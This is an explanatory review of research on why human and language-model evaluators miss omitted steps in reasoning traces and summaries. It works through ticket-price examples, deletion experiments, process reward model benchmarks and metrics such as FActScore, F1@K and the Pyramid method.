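# Why evaluators fail to notice what is missing from a reasoning trace

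## What counts as missing, and how detection is measured

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before or alongside its answer. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) distinguishes the query, which is everything the model receives, from the trace and the answer. Most evaluation methods split the trace into steps, often at the end of each sentence or at each blank line.

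A reasoning trace can contain errors even when its answer is right. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark of olympiad-level mathematics in which 51.8% of the solutions with correct answers contained an error. Developers therefore grade traces as well as answers, and safety researchers read traces for signs of unwanted behaviour. An evaluator is any person or model that judges a trace. Human reading is slow and expensive, so the evaluator is often another language model, called a judge, which is prompted to return a verdict or a score.

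A text can fail by commission, when it contains something wrong, invented or altered, or by omission, when it lacks something it needed. Evaluators often catch errors of commission but miss omissions. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people and, separately, six models to look for errors in traces about moral situations, and both groups had the most trouble with omissions. Measuring this difference takes care, because "missing" has several meanings and because an evaluator can find every omission by flagging every text.

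### A worked example

Tickets for a show cost $12 each. Groups of ten or more get 25% off the tickets, and delivery costs $6 per order. Twelve people are going. A complete trace for the total price has four steps:

1. Twelve is at least ten, so the discount applies.
2. 12 × 12 = 144.
3. 144 × 0.75 = 108.
4. 108 + 6 = 114.

If someone deletes step 1, the trace opens with 144 and then multiplies by 0.75. A reader who glances back at the question sees that twelve people qualify and carries on. If step 3 is deleted instead, the trace jumps from "12 × 12 = 144" to "108 + 6 = 114" without showing where 108 came from. An error of commission at the same place would change step 3 to "144 × 0.75 = 118" and leave the other lines unchanged. That equation is false, and 118 doesn't match the 108 on the next line.

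Two standard measures describe these versions. Precision is the share of the written steps that are correct. Recall, or coverage, is the share of the required steps that the trace contains. *THINK-Bench* (2025) applies both measures to text problems, *MME-CoT* (2025) to questions about images, and *VCR-Bench* (2025) to questions about video.

| Version | Steps written | Correct steps | Precision | Recall |
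|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 4 | 4 | 4/4 = 1 | 4/4 = 1 |
| Step 1 deleted | 3 | 3 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Step 3 deleted | 3 | 3 | 3/3 = 1 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Step 3 altered to 118 | 4 | 3 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Deleting *k* steps from a correct trace of *n* steps lowers both the numerator and the denominator of precision by *k*. Precision is then (*n* − *k*)/(*n* − *k*), which equals 1 as long as any steps remain, while recall falls to (*n* − *k*)/*n*. An evaluator who checks only whether each written step is true will therefore find nothing wrong.

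Without step 3, step 4 is arguably incoherent. Lee and Hockenmaier use that term for a step that relies on something the earlier steps do not supply, and their example is a trace that proceeds to "add 42 to 16" without having explained the 42. Such a step can still be valid, since it follows from the query and the earlier steps once someone works out the part in between. An evaluator who marked incoherent steps as wrong would give the trace without step 3 a precision of 2/3. *MME-CoT* is more lenient. It accepts a step that matches the reference solution or is logically correct, and "108 + 6 = 114" meets both conditions.

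Real models can show a wide gap between the two measures. In early 2025, *MME-CoT* reported a precision of 85.4% and a recall of 51.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, so most of what the model wrote was right, but about half of the required steps were absent. Recall is only as good as the list of required steps used to compute it. A solver could discount the single ticket first (12 × 0.75 = 9) and then multiply by twelve, without ever writing 144. That valid trace would get less than full recall when scored against the four steps above. *MME-CoT* deals with this by asking annotators for every workable method and computing recall on the one that matches best.

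*MME-CoT* and *VCR-Bench* also combine the two measures into one number, F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum. In the ticket example, the trace scores 0.86 after either deletion and 0.75 after the alteration. The altered trace has lost the same required step as the trace without step 3, but it scores lower because the alteration also reduces precision.

### Three things called "missing"

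Recall also counts a missing step 1 the same as a missing step 3, though few readers would. How much a missing step matters depends on whether a reader can reasonably be expected to fill it in.

Mathematicians often leave steps out of proofs. Hamami's *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference* discusses the philosopher Don Fallis's classification of proof gaps, in which a gap is "enthymematic" if the author has a full argument in mind but does not state all of it. Authors leave such gaps to make communication easier, since readers can rebuild the unstated steps from common knowledge. Hamami also considers a stricter standard, under which a proof has a gap wherever it lacks an explicit formal derivation. Most ordinary proofs are full of gaps by that standard, including those that mathematicians regard as complete. Step 1 of the ticket trace belongs with these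 harmless omissions. Which omissions count as harmless is partly a matter of taste. Lee and Hockenmaier mention a trivial statement, "A part of something is present in that something", that one group of annotators marked as necessary to an explanation and another group marked as unnecessary.

A step that readers can supply may still be false. With eight people instead of twelve, a trace might read 8 × 12 = 96, 96 × 0.75 = 72, 72 + 6 = 78. Every equation is correct, but the total is wrong because eight people do not get the discount, and the trace leaves out the false claim that they do. Park and colleagues raise the same worry that readers who find a missing step too obvious to mention may accept the conclusion without asking whether the unstated premise holds.

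Step 3 is different because the conclusion depends on 108, and without this step the trace doesn't show how 144 became 108. A reader who has the question can reconstruct this step too, with one multiplication, but they would then be checking their own arithmetic rather than the model's. If the discount rate had come from a table that only the model had consulted, no reader could reconstruct the step.

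How much this matters depends on what the evaluator has to decide. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, gave judges worked solutions with a required step missing and asked whether the answer followed. Madiraju calls it "defensible" to pass such a solution if a reader can infer the step from the rest of the text. In the ticket trace without step 3, the answer arguably follows even though a required step isn't shown. An experiment that asks judges whether the answer follows, but scores their replies as if it had asked whether every required step is shown, will overstate how badly they do.

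People also call a trace incomplete when it leaves out something that influenced the model's answer. Suppose the query had included a remark that the organiser expects to pay $114, and the model settled on 114 because of that remark and then wrote out the four steps. Precision and recall would both be 1 and the argument would be sound, but the trace would be a poor record of how the model reached its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) proposes evaluating two things separately: validity, or whether the trace is a sound line of reasoning, and faithfulness, or whether it reflects what the model relied on. The vocabulary is not settled, and Lee and Hockenmaier note that many authors use "faithfulness" to mean consistency with the query and the earlier steps.

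An omission is plainly a fault in the argument only when the conclusion depends on the missing step. It is normal to leave out a step that any competent reader can supply, as long as that step is true. Failing to mention an influence does not change how good the argument is.

### How experiments create omissions

Existing texts do not come with a list of what they lack, so researchers who want to test whether an evaluator notices omissions usually create them. They start from a text that they have verified as complete, delete a known item, and keep the original, often called the clean twin, for comparison. Many also produce a version with an error of commission, to test the same evaluator on both kinds of fault. In *C²-Faith*, for instance, Mittal and Arike (2026) deleted varying shares of the middle steps from human-checked mathematical solutions.

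Most of the labour goes into checking the traces. Park and colleagues had a model write clean traces, screened them with a second model, and then had two annotators verify them. They then edited the traces to contain omissions, contradictions or invented details. The annotators checked the edited traces, confirming the intended error in 95.8% of cases and finding an unintended extra one in 3.3%.

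Deleting a sentence doesn't always remove the fact it states. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) mapped 1,791 facts in complete clinical notes, the written records of medical consultations, and found that 32% appeared in more than one place. When they tried to remove every trace of a fact, a panel of models accepted only 71 of 126 attempts. In most of the failures, the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally. An experimenter who deletes one sentence and marks the judge wrong for not reporting an omission may be penalising a correct verdict.

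With this design, we know what the experimenter removed but not whether the text needed it. A random deletion can remove a step like the first one in the ticket trace as easily as a step like the third.

### Measures of detection

The detection rate is the share of damaged texts that an evaluator flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of complete, correct texts that the same evaluator flags. Neither is worth much alone, as a small example shows. Give two judges 100 traces with an omission and 100 intact ones:

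| | Damaged traces flagged | Intact traces flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 40 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Judge B | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

Judge B has the higher detection rate, but it flags 60% of traces whether or not anything is missing, so flagging 60% of them at random would give the same result. Suppose both judges evaluate 1,000 traces, of which 100 have an omission. Judge A flags 40 of those 100 and 45 of the 900 intact traces, so nearly half of its 85 flags are correct. Judge B flags 600 traces, of which 60 have an omission. That is 10%, the same share as in the full set.

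Both problems occur in actual judges. One judge that Fox and colleagues tested flagged 40.3% of the notes with omissions and 31.8% of the clean notes, so its flags only weakly distinguished the two. A small model in Madiraju's experiment replied "VALID" to 148 of 150 items. It never raised a false alarm on an intact solution, but it was useless for detecting omissions. Some tasks call for a count instead of a rate. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed answer keys that were each missing two valid entries. The largest model restored 37.5% of the missing entries, compared with 14.8% for the next largest, but it also proposed 5.46 additions for each key that was already complete, compared with 1.18 for the smaller model.

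Many judges return a score, say from 0 to 10, and someone has to choose a threshold and flag the texts that score below it. Raising the threshold increases both detection and false alarms. The detection and false-alarm rates at the chosen threshold are the judge's operating point. Fox and colleagues call detection usable only if it exceeds the false-alarm rate by more than chance while false alarms stay at or below 10%. That ceiling is a judgement about how many false alarms a deployed system could tolerate, and a different use might justify a different ceiling.

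To compare judges without fixing a threshold, researchers plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold and take the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen damaged trace scores below a randomly chosen intact one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose a judge gives three damaged traces the scores 5, 7 and 9, and three intact traces 8, 9 and 10. Of the nine possible pairs of a damaged and an intact trace, the damaged trace scores lower in seven and ties in one, so the AUC is 7.5/9, or 0.83.

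Paired discrimination compares each damaged text only with its own clean twin. It is the share of pairs in which the damaged version scores lower, plus half the share of ties, and chance is again 0.5. If the damaged traces that scored 5, 7 and 9 have clean twins that scored 8, 9 and 10 respectively, the judge has ranked every pair correctly and paired discrimination is 1. But no threshold separates the two groups, because the highest damaged score (9) is above the lowest clean score (8). Fox and colleagues therefore treat paired discrimination as a ceiling on what a judge can do, since in practice the judge sees a single text without its twin.

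Measuring both detection and false alarms helps distinguish a better judge from one that simply flags more traces. Park and colleagues tried three prompts on the same detection task. A generic prompt caught 31% of omissions, with false alarms on 20% of clean traces. A prompt that described the types of error caught 79% with the same false-alarm rate. A third prompt, aimed specifically at omissions, caught 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%. Park and colleagues describe the overall result as a trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. That description fits the change from the second prompt to the third much better than the change from the first to the second, which raised detection by 48 points without increasing false alarms.

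## What judges do when steps are deleted from a reasoning trace

For their deletion experiment, Mittal and Arike used PRM800K, a collection of model-written solutions to competition-style mathematics problems. People had labelled each step of these solutions as correct and useful, neutral, or wrong. Mittal and Arike kept 450 solutions in which every step was labelled correct and useful. The median solution had 13 steps.

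They then damaged the middle of each solution (roughly from 30% to 90% of its length) in two ways, so that a judge could not succeed by inspecting only the first or last step. For the commission test, a language model rewrote one step so that it sounded plausible but no longer followed from the earlier ones, for example by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x". For the omission test, they deleted 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the middle steps at random, which produced 1,800 shortened traces. The judges were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini and DeepSeek's V3.1.

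### Finding a replaced step

Mittal and Arike used two tasks to test the judge on the replaced steps. In the single-step task, the judge read the trace up to the replaced step and decided whether that step followed from the ones before it. In the whole-trace task, the judge read the full trace and either gave the position of the first faulty step or reported that there was none. They also ran both tasks on the undamaged solutions to measure false alarms.

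| Judge | Single step: replaced step flagged | Single step: correct step flagged | Whole trace: damaged trace flagged | Whole trace: intact trace flagged | Whole trace: exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% | 57.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% | 55.8% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% | 68.0% |

All three judges did well on single steps. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most replaced steps, but it also objected to almost 30% of correct ones, so o4-mini was the better judge overall. When the judges had to search a whole trace, they still flagged about nine in ten damaged traces, but they named the right step in only 56% to 68% of them. They also flagged 40% to 55% of the flawless traces. When a judge reported an error in a damaged trace, the location it gave was within two steps of the right place 76% to 81% of the time,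 and was too early on average.

Some of these false alarms may come from how Mittal and Arike designed the tasks. They left the original problem out of both prompts, yet in the single-step task they told the judge that a step follows only if the earlier steps contain everything needed to derive it. In the ticket trace, a judge without the question couldn't know that delivery costs $6. It would be reasonable for the judge to object to "108 + 6 = 114", but the objection would count as a false alarm.

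The judges' success also depended on what the replaced step looked like. The steps o4-mini caught had a higher density of mathematical symbols than the ones it missed, which more often used procedural wording such as "let" or "substitute". Mittal and Arike suggest that formulas give a judge something definite to compare with the earlier steps.

### Scoring a trace with steps removed

The judges scored the shortened traces on how much of the necessary reasoning was present, using a 0–4 scale that Scott Emmons and colleagues designed for work on monitoring. A 4 means that all the reasoning is there, a 3 that most of it is, and a 2 that several important steps are missing. This time the judges noticed that reasoning was missing. GPT-4.1 also gave each trace a reference score on the same scale, but with access to the original trace and a list of the deleted steps.

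In a 13-step solution, the middle part has eight steps, so deleting "70%" removes six of the 13, or just under half. The table below gives the mean scores. For rough comparison, its third column shows the share of steps still present in a 13-step trace, multiplied by four to put it on the same scale.

| Middle steps deleted | Steps lost out of 13 | Share left × 4 | Reference | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
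|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 3.69 | 3.47 | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 |
| 30% | 3 | 3.08 | 3.06 | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 |
| 50% | 4 | 2.77 | 2.44 | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 |
| 70% | 6 | 2.15 | 2.17 | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

Every judge's mean score fell as more steps were deleted, but by less than the reference score. Between the lightest and the heaviest deletion, the reference score dropped by 1.30 points, while GPT-4.1's dropped by 0.87, o4-mini's by 0.84 and DeepSeek-V3.1's by 0.61. With six steps deleted from a typical trace, 57% of o4-mini's scores and 75% of DeepSeek-V3.1's were still 3 or 4.

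The judges were also poor at telling which traces the deletions had damaged most. Mittal and Arike measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the traces in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. At 70% deletion, the correlation with the reference scores was 0.33 for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini and 0.15 for DeepSeek-V3.1. At 10%, it was 0.13 for GPT-4.1, 0.15 for o4-mini and −0.01 for DeepSeek-V3.1. These figures probably understate the judges' ability a little, because all the traces within one deletion level have lost a similar share of their steps and a five-point scale allows few distinctions. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the top score to 95% of the traces at 10% deletion, which leaves almost no order to compare.

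The most obvious objection is that GPT-4.1 produced the reference scores and was also one of the judges. Mittal and Arike reply that this gave it no advantage, since o4-mini's mean was closer to the reference at every deletion level. The overlap is also useful because it lets us compare GPT-4.1's scores for the same traces, on the same scale, with and without the original. At 70% deletion, its mean score was 2.95 when it saw only the shortened trace and 2.17 when it also saw the removed steps. Part of that difference may be due to suggestion, since a list headed "removed steps" could lead the model to expect a damaged text. Human scores would show how much, but Mittal and Arike did not collect any.

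Some of the randomly deleted steps may also have been unnecessary, since PRM800K solutions are wordy. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a correct PRM800K solution in which two of the seven steps are "That's the final answer" and a sentence repeating the answer. Mittal and Arike's filter removed solutions with neutral steps, which should have excluded much of this padding but may have left some steps that a reader could fill in.

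More seriously, Mittal and Arike do not report how the judges scored the intact traces. Without those scores, nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate or check whether a judge ranked each shortened trace below its original. They also used one prompt per task, and in the coverage prompt they told the judges that the solutions had reached correct answers, which may have encouraged generous scores. They acknowledge that a better prompt or a finer scale might remove part of the problem.

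The results also do not allow a direct comparison between the two kinds of fault, because the 92% detection rate for replaced steps and the mean coverage score of 3.75 are in different units, and the judges were answering different questions.

### Asking whether the answer follows

Madiraju tested four judges on worked solutions to school-level word problems from the GSM8K dataset. Each judge saw solutions in three versions: intact, with a required computational step deleted, or with a plausible but invented supporting fact added. For both kinds of fault, Madiraju asked the same question, whether the answer followed, and offered the same two verdicts. The judges were small open models with between about 2 and 26 billion parameters, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family.

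| Judge | Intact solutions flagged | Solutions with a deleted step flagged | Solutions with an invented fact flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.3% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 2.0% | 4.7% | 29.3% |

The judges passed between 78% and 99% of the solutions with a deleted step. The three smaller models flagged invented facts about as rarely as deletions, so their results show general leniency rather than a specific failure to notice omissions. Gemma-4-26B flagged about 44 of 150 solutions with an invented fact, but it barely distinguished solutions with a deleted step from intact ones, flagging seven of 150 and three of 150 respectively.

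Madiraju had predicted the opposite, that judges would be more forgiving of invented support than of gaps. Madiraju now suggests that the abilities to detect these two flaws develop separately as models grow, because an inserted claim is visible in the text, while noticing a missing step requires reconstructing the intended derivation. But the evidence for a trend with size is weak, because only one judge showed the difference, and it ran at reduced numerical precision and on different software from the others.

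Madiraju acknowledges that some of these passes are defensible, because the judges had to decide only whether the answer followed. Testing the smaller judges on solutions with plain arithmetic errors would show whether they reliably reject anything, and explicitly asking the larger judge to check for completeness would show whether it can find a gap.

### When models do notice a gap

The same four models were much better at noticing missing information when they had to answer a question themselves. In Madiraju's main experiment, each item was a word problem followed by a question that the problem did not give enough information to answer. The question added a premise that the problem did not support. Some of these premises were usable, meaning they supplied a number to calculate with, and others were inert.

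In one problem, Jones has 14 items to sell at an unstated price. When asked for the total in dollars "given that Jones was born in Ohio", the model replied that there was no financial information and that it could not determine the total. When asked the same thing "given that Jones sells each of them for $3", it multiplied 14 by 3 and answered 42. The problem supports neither premise, but the model mentioned the missing price only when the premise didn't supply one.

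This pattern held for all four models, whether the premise concerned a person in the problem or someone the problem never mentioned. With a usable premise, the models were 8 to 30 percentage points less likely to point out that the question was unanswerable and 9 to 37 points more likely to commit to an answer. Gemma-4-26B flagged 91% of questions with an inert premise about someone in the problem and 79% of those with a usable one. All 16 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. An automatic text search classified the replies, and Madiraju checked only 40 of them by hand. That check exposed a fault in the search rules that had made the difference look smaller.

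The answer of 42 is not a mistake, because people often ask "given that" questions expecting the listener to accept the premise, and Madiraju did not tell the models to reject premises missing from the problem. The experiment does show that whether the models check depends on whether they can continue without checking.

Madiraju found a similar pattern in a smaller experiment with Gemma-4-E2B. The model received a partly completed chain of thought in which one intermediate value was either missing or wrong. When the value was missing from the middle of the chain, the model still reached the correct answer 77.5% of the time. When the value in that position was wrong, it did so 22.5% of the time. Across all positions, it flagged the wrong value in only 34% of cases. A gap can therefore be less harmful than an error when a model is solving a problem, because the model can often work out the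 missing value. That ability may also explain some of the leniency in judging. A solution with one deleted calculation usually still contains the result on a later line, so the judge has what it needs to continue.

Madiraju tried telling a model to check each question before replying, and it did not help. When Gemma-4-E2B had to first label each question as one to answer, query or reject, its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%. Its rate of rejecting questions with a contradictory premise fell from 30% to 5%. This was one prompt on one small model, so a different instruction might work better.

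### Trained step scorers

The judges described so far are general-purpose models that follow a prompt. Developers also train process reward models specifically to give each written reasoning step one score. They use the scores to reward good steps in training or to choose among candidate solutions. A missing step gets no score, so the fault can show up only in the score of a later step.

Song and colleagues tested both kinds of model on 6,216 traces. GPT-4o had rewritten correct PRM800K solutions to contain particular types of fault, including missing conditions. In their example, the original problem is |*x* − 3| = 5, with solutions 8 and −2. The altered problem is (√(*x* − 3))² = 5, and the altered trace presents it as the same equation and again gives 8 and −2 as solutions. It omits the condition that *x* must be at least 3 for the square root to be a real number, so it wrongly includes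 −2.

Unlike a deleted step, the missing condition makes some of the written steps false, so an evaluator has something to find. The models still flagged few of the faulty steps. The next table compares missing conditions with two types of errors of commission: subtly altered statements and rules applied where they do not hold. Each cell gives the share of faulty steps flagged, followed by the share of correct steps flagged in the same traces.

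| Model | Missing condition | Subtly altered statement | Rule from the wrong setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.7% / 11.2% | 39.3% / 9.5% | 80.4% / 18.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 28.0% / 9.5% | 37.0% / 8.2% | 77.2% / 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 24.1% / 6.2% | 44.3% / 6.1% | 58.7% / 9.9% |

Missing conditions were the hardest of the three types for every model, including the trained step scorer in the last row. Models did far worse on them than on misapplied rules, but only somewhat worse than on subtle alterations, at least for GPT-4o and Gemini. Part of the difficulty is therefore that some faults are inconspicuous, whether or not anything is missing. People found missing conditions no harder than misapplied rules. On a combined measure, human volunteers scored 81.6 on missing conditions and 81.3 on misapplied rules, while GPT-4o scored 62.5 and 70.7. The human figures come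 from 50 traces of each type.

Results on a second benchmark are more favourable. *Socratic-PRMBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) sorts faults by the kind of reasoning involved and includes several forms of incompleteness, such as a plan that leaves out a necessary sub-problem. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.4 on incomplete plans and 68.0 on unsound ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.3 and 68.5. GPT-4o scored higher on traces missing a key definition or principle (74.1) than on traces that had gathered one incorrectly (64.9).

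The two sets of results are hard to reconcile exactly, but how the items were built probably explains some of the difference. Li and colleagues kept only traces in which Gemini 2.5 Pro also found a real reasoning error of the intended type, and the average trace contained three faulty steps. In one of their examples, the trace never works out the constant in the solution of a differential equation, and the constant stays undetermined through to a flawed final answer, which leaves plenty of evidence of the omission. Using a single score for each type of fault can also hide differences. GPT-4o's combined scores for missing conditions and misapplied rules in PRMBench are only about 8 points apart, although it flagged 35% of the faulty steps in one case and 80% in the other.

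Step scorers have improved since then, but missing conditions remain a weak point. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a model that reads the steps after the one it is scoring, as well as its own verdicts on earlier steps. Its larger version scored 74.6 overall on PRMBench and 65.9 on missing conditions, compared with 68.2 and 60.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. Its score was lower only on circular reasoning. The model checks whether each step agrees with earlier ones, whether later steps use it sensibly, whether it helps solve the problem and whether it is correct, but it does not check directly whether anything is missing.

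Step scorers are biased towards approving steps, which is one reason detection is low in general. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) traces this bias partly to training data. Even a failed solution often has many correct steps before its first serious error, so correct labels can outnumber incorrect ones. This bias would make every type of fault harder to detect, so it cannot explain why missing conditions are detected less often than misapplied rules.

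A deletion test on these models would also have to account for length. *EST-PRM* (2026) reports a stress test of five public step scorers on 4,687 traces, using changes that should not have affected the scores. Two of the models were most sensitive to added steps. If padding can change a model's scores, removing steps might too, regardless of what those steps contained.

### Stronger judges, and what passing a trace means

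The judges in the two deletion experiments were either from 2025 or fairly small, so the results may not carry over to the best current models. There is some evidence from stronger models, but it comes from different tasks. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports a manual review of mistakes that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 made when checking research and coding work against lists of requirements. A common mistake was to treat a requirement as fully met on partial evidence, and Gemini and Claude occasionally overlooked missing steps. The models seldom failed on the same items, with an average overlap of 16% in research tasks and 21% in coding. The review shows that stronger judges still overlook missing steps, but it doesn't report how often.

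*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that small open models missed errors in proofs more often than frontier models did, by an average of 13.3 percentage points, with almost no difference in false alarms. But both kinds of model sometimes repaired a faulty proof with their own argument and then passed it without mentioning the fault.

Such a repair is harmless only if the missing step was true. In both deletion experiments, the experimenters removed steps from correct solutions, so anyone who rebuilt a missing step correctly would have reached the same correct answer. The high scores and pass rates are good evidence that these judges are insensitive to deletion, but much weaker evidence that they would accept an invalid argument, such as the ticket trace that gave eight people the group discount. Testing this would require solutions whose missing step is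 false and whose remaining steps are all correct. Song and colleagues' missing-condition traces come closest, since the omission there leads to a wrong conclusion, and GPT-4o still failed to flag about two-thirds of the faulty steps.

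## Why scores for summaries and factual answers miss omissions

Mittal and Arike asked their judges how much of the reasoning was present, so the judges had a chance to notice a gap. Many scores for summaries and factual answers measure only precision, which is how much of what a text says is correct. With such a score, even a perfect evaluator would give full marks to an accurate text that omits something vital.

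### Scoring only what an answer states

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced a widely used score of this kind. They designed it for long answers, which usually mix true and false statements. An evaluator splits the answer into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checks each fact against a chosen source such as Wikipedia. The score for one answer is

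FActScore = (facts the source supports) / (facts the answer states).

A model's FActScore is an average over only the requests it answers, so refusals do not count. When people scored biographies written by ChatGPT this way, the model got 58.3%, but it had declined 14.2% of the requests. If each refusal had counted as zero, the score would have been 50.0%.

The ratio also doesn't reflect differences in length. On an automatic version of the score, the small models Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B both got about 40%. But Alpaca's biographies made 17 factual claims on average and Vicuna's made 46, so Vicuna's contained more than twice as many true claims and more than twice as many false ones.

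Min and colleagues state that FActScore measures precision and not recall, and they recommend reporting it with the refusal rate and the average number of facts. Their example of a precise but incomplete answer is a short biography of Mary I of England. It says that she was queen, that her father's annulment put her status in doubt, and that she lost her place in the line of succession, but it omits how she regained that place and came to the throne. A later open-source version, *OpenFActScore* (2025), keeps the same ratio and still gives every stated fact equal weight.

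A score like this can even rise when someone deletes material. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) tested systems that edit a model's answer so that evidence from the web supports it. Human raters judged what share of the sentences the evidence fully supported, and separately whether the edit preserved the intent of the original. An older editor, EFEC, often cut a passage to one sentence or dropped the later sentences. On answers to factual questions, EFEC raised the share of supported sentences from 35.4% to 48.3%, while the paper's own system reached 43.4%. But EFEC preserved the original intent in 16% of cases, compared with 90% for the paper's system.

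Mittal and Arike cite both works in support of a different claim. They argue that judges treat surface coherence as evidence of completeness, and that this mirrors earlier findings on summarisation and factual precision, but neither work shows this. *RARR* is about editing answers rather than evaluating summaries, and its raters noticed the lost content when they compared the edit with the original. Min and colleagues did find that ChatGPT was too generous as an automatic fact-checker, erring mostly by marking unsupported facts as supported. But those facts were in the text, so the errors ChatGPT missed were not omissions. The two works are good evidence that a measure without recall ignores omissions, but Mittal and Arike have to rely on their own deletion experiment to show that evaluators overrate incomplete texts.

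### Adding recall by counting facts

In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues added a form of recall in their work on SAFE, an automatic method for checking long answers. They chose a number *K* of supported facts that an answer needs for full recall. If an answer states *N* facts, of which *S* are supported, then

- precision *P* = *S*/*N*
- recall *R* = *S*/*K*, with a maximum of 1
- F1@K = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), or 0 if no fact is supported.

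Suppose one answer gives three facts, all true, and another gives 40 facts, of which 36 are true. With *K* = 40, the scores are:

| Answer | FActScore | Recall | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 facts, all true | 3/3 = 1.00 | 3/40 = 0.075 | 0.14 |
| 40 facts, 36 true | 36/40 = 0.90 | 36/40 = 0.90 | 0.90 |

FActScore ranks the three-fact answer first, while F1@K puts it far behind. The F1@K ranking would change only if *K* were very small. With *K* at 3 or lower, the short answer would rank first because it would have full recall as well as full precision.

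This kind of recall penalises short answers, but it does not measure whether the facts are important. A biography of Mary I with 40 true facts about her wardrobe and household would have a precision, recall and F1@K of 1 without mentioning that she was queen, and adding that fact would not change the score.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined *VERISCORE* (2024), a scoring method that uses F1@K, and found that it counted repeated and irrelevant claims as supported. Some answers from a model trained with a factuality reward drifted from the requested subject but still earned a high reward.

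The usual way of setting *K* does not help either. *VERISCORE* uses the median number of facts in the answers of all the models being compared, so recall depends on how much other models wrote, and a fact that all of them left out never enters the calculation. The exact value of *K* may have only a small effect. When *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* recalculated *K* from different sets of models, scores fell by only 0.01 to 0.02 and the ranking stayed the same apart from one tie, although one method's improvement was no longer statistically significant.

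Researchers count facts because it is hard to define the complete set of facts that an open-ended answer should contain, a task that *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls infeasible. In *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) accept that no definite set exists, but object that a count does not show which facts are missing. They assume that a set of background texts contains the key information, and measure what share of the relevant facts in those texts the answer covers.

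### Starting from the content a summary needs

A summary has a source text, which makes it easier to say what belongs in the summary. In *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007), several people summarise the same documents, and annotators mark the pieces of meaning that recur, called summary content units. The weight of a unit is the number of summaries that contain it. In one example, six people summarised news about an executive whose move from General Motors to Volkswagen led to an industrial espionage case. All six mentioned the move, so that unit has a weight of 6. Three mentioned that it happened in March 1993, so the date has a weight of 3.

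The method has two main scores, the original and the modified, and only the modified score reliably penalises omissions. Both add up the weights of the units in a new summary and divide by the highest total possible for a given number of units. The original score uses the number of units in the summary being evaluated, while the modified score uses the average number in the human summaries.

Suppose four people's summaries yield six units with weights 4, 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1. The weights add up to 16, so the average human summary has four units. A new summary contains just one of the units with weight 4. Its original score is 4/4 = 1, because no unit has a higher weight. Its modified score divides by the total weight of the top four units instead, which gives 4/(4 + 4 + 3 + 2) = 4/13, or 0.31. Nenkova and colleagues describe the original score as similar to precision and the modified one as corresponding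 to recall. A score based on a list of important content can therefore still miss omissions if it compares a short summary only with the best summary of the same length.

Weighting also separates serious omissions from minor ones. A four-unit summary with weights 4, 4, 3 and 1 scores 12/13, or 0.92. One that leaves out a top unit and has weights 4, 3, 2 and 2 scores 11/13, or 0.85. In a 2005 comparison of summarisation systems, the modified score distinguished the systems better than the original and agreed more closely with other human ratings. However, scoring this way requires collecting several human summaries of every set of documents.

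Newer methods use a simpler list. Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, a different team from the one behind PRMBench, score a summary against key facts, which are short sentences that each express one important piece of information. They define

- faithfulness = (summary sentences without a factual error) / (all summary sentences)
- completeness = (key facts the summary covers) / (all key facts).

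In one example, only one of a summary's three sentences is free of errors, so its faithfulness score is 33%, but it covers three of four key facts, so its completeness score is 75%. One score therefore can't replace the other. *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026), which uses the completeness score, notes that this score does not directly assess whether a summary agrees with its source.

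Unlike the Pyramid method, *FineSurE* counts all key facts equally, so its score depends heavily on which facts are listed. It uses human-written lists where they exist and otherwise has a language model extract the facts. In *UniSumEval* (2024), several models propose key facts, and people check that each is significant, correct and relevant.

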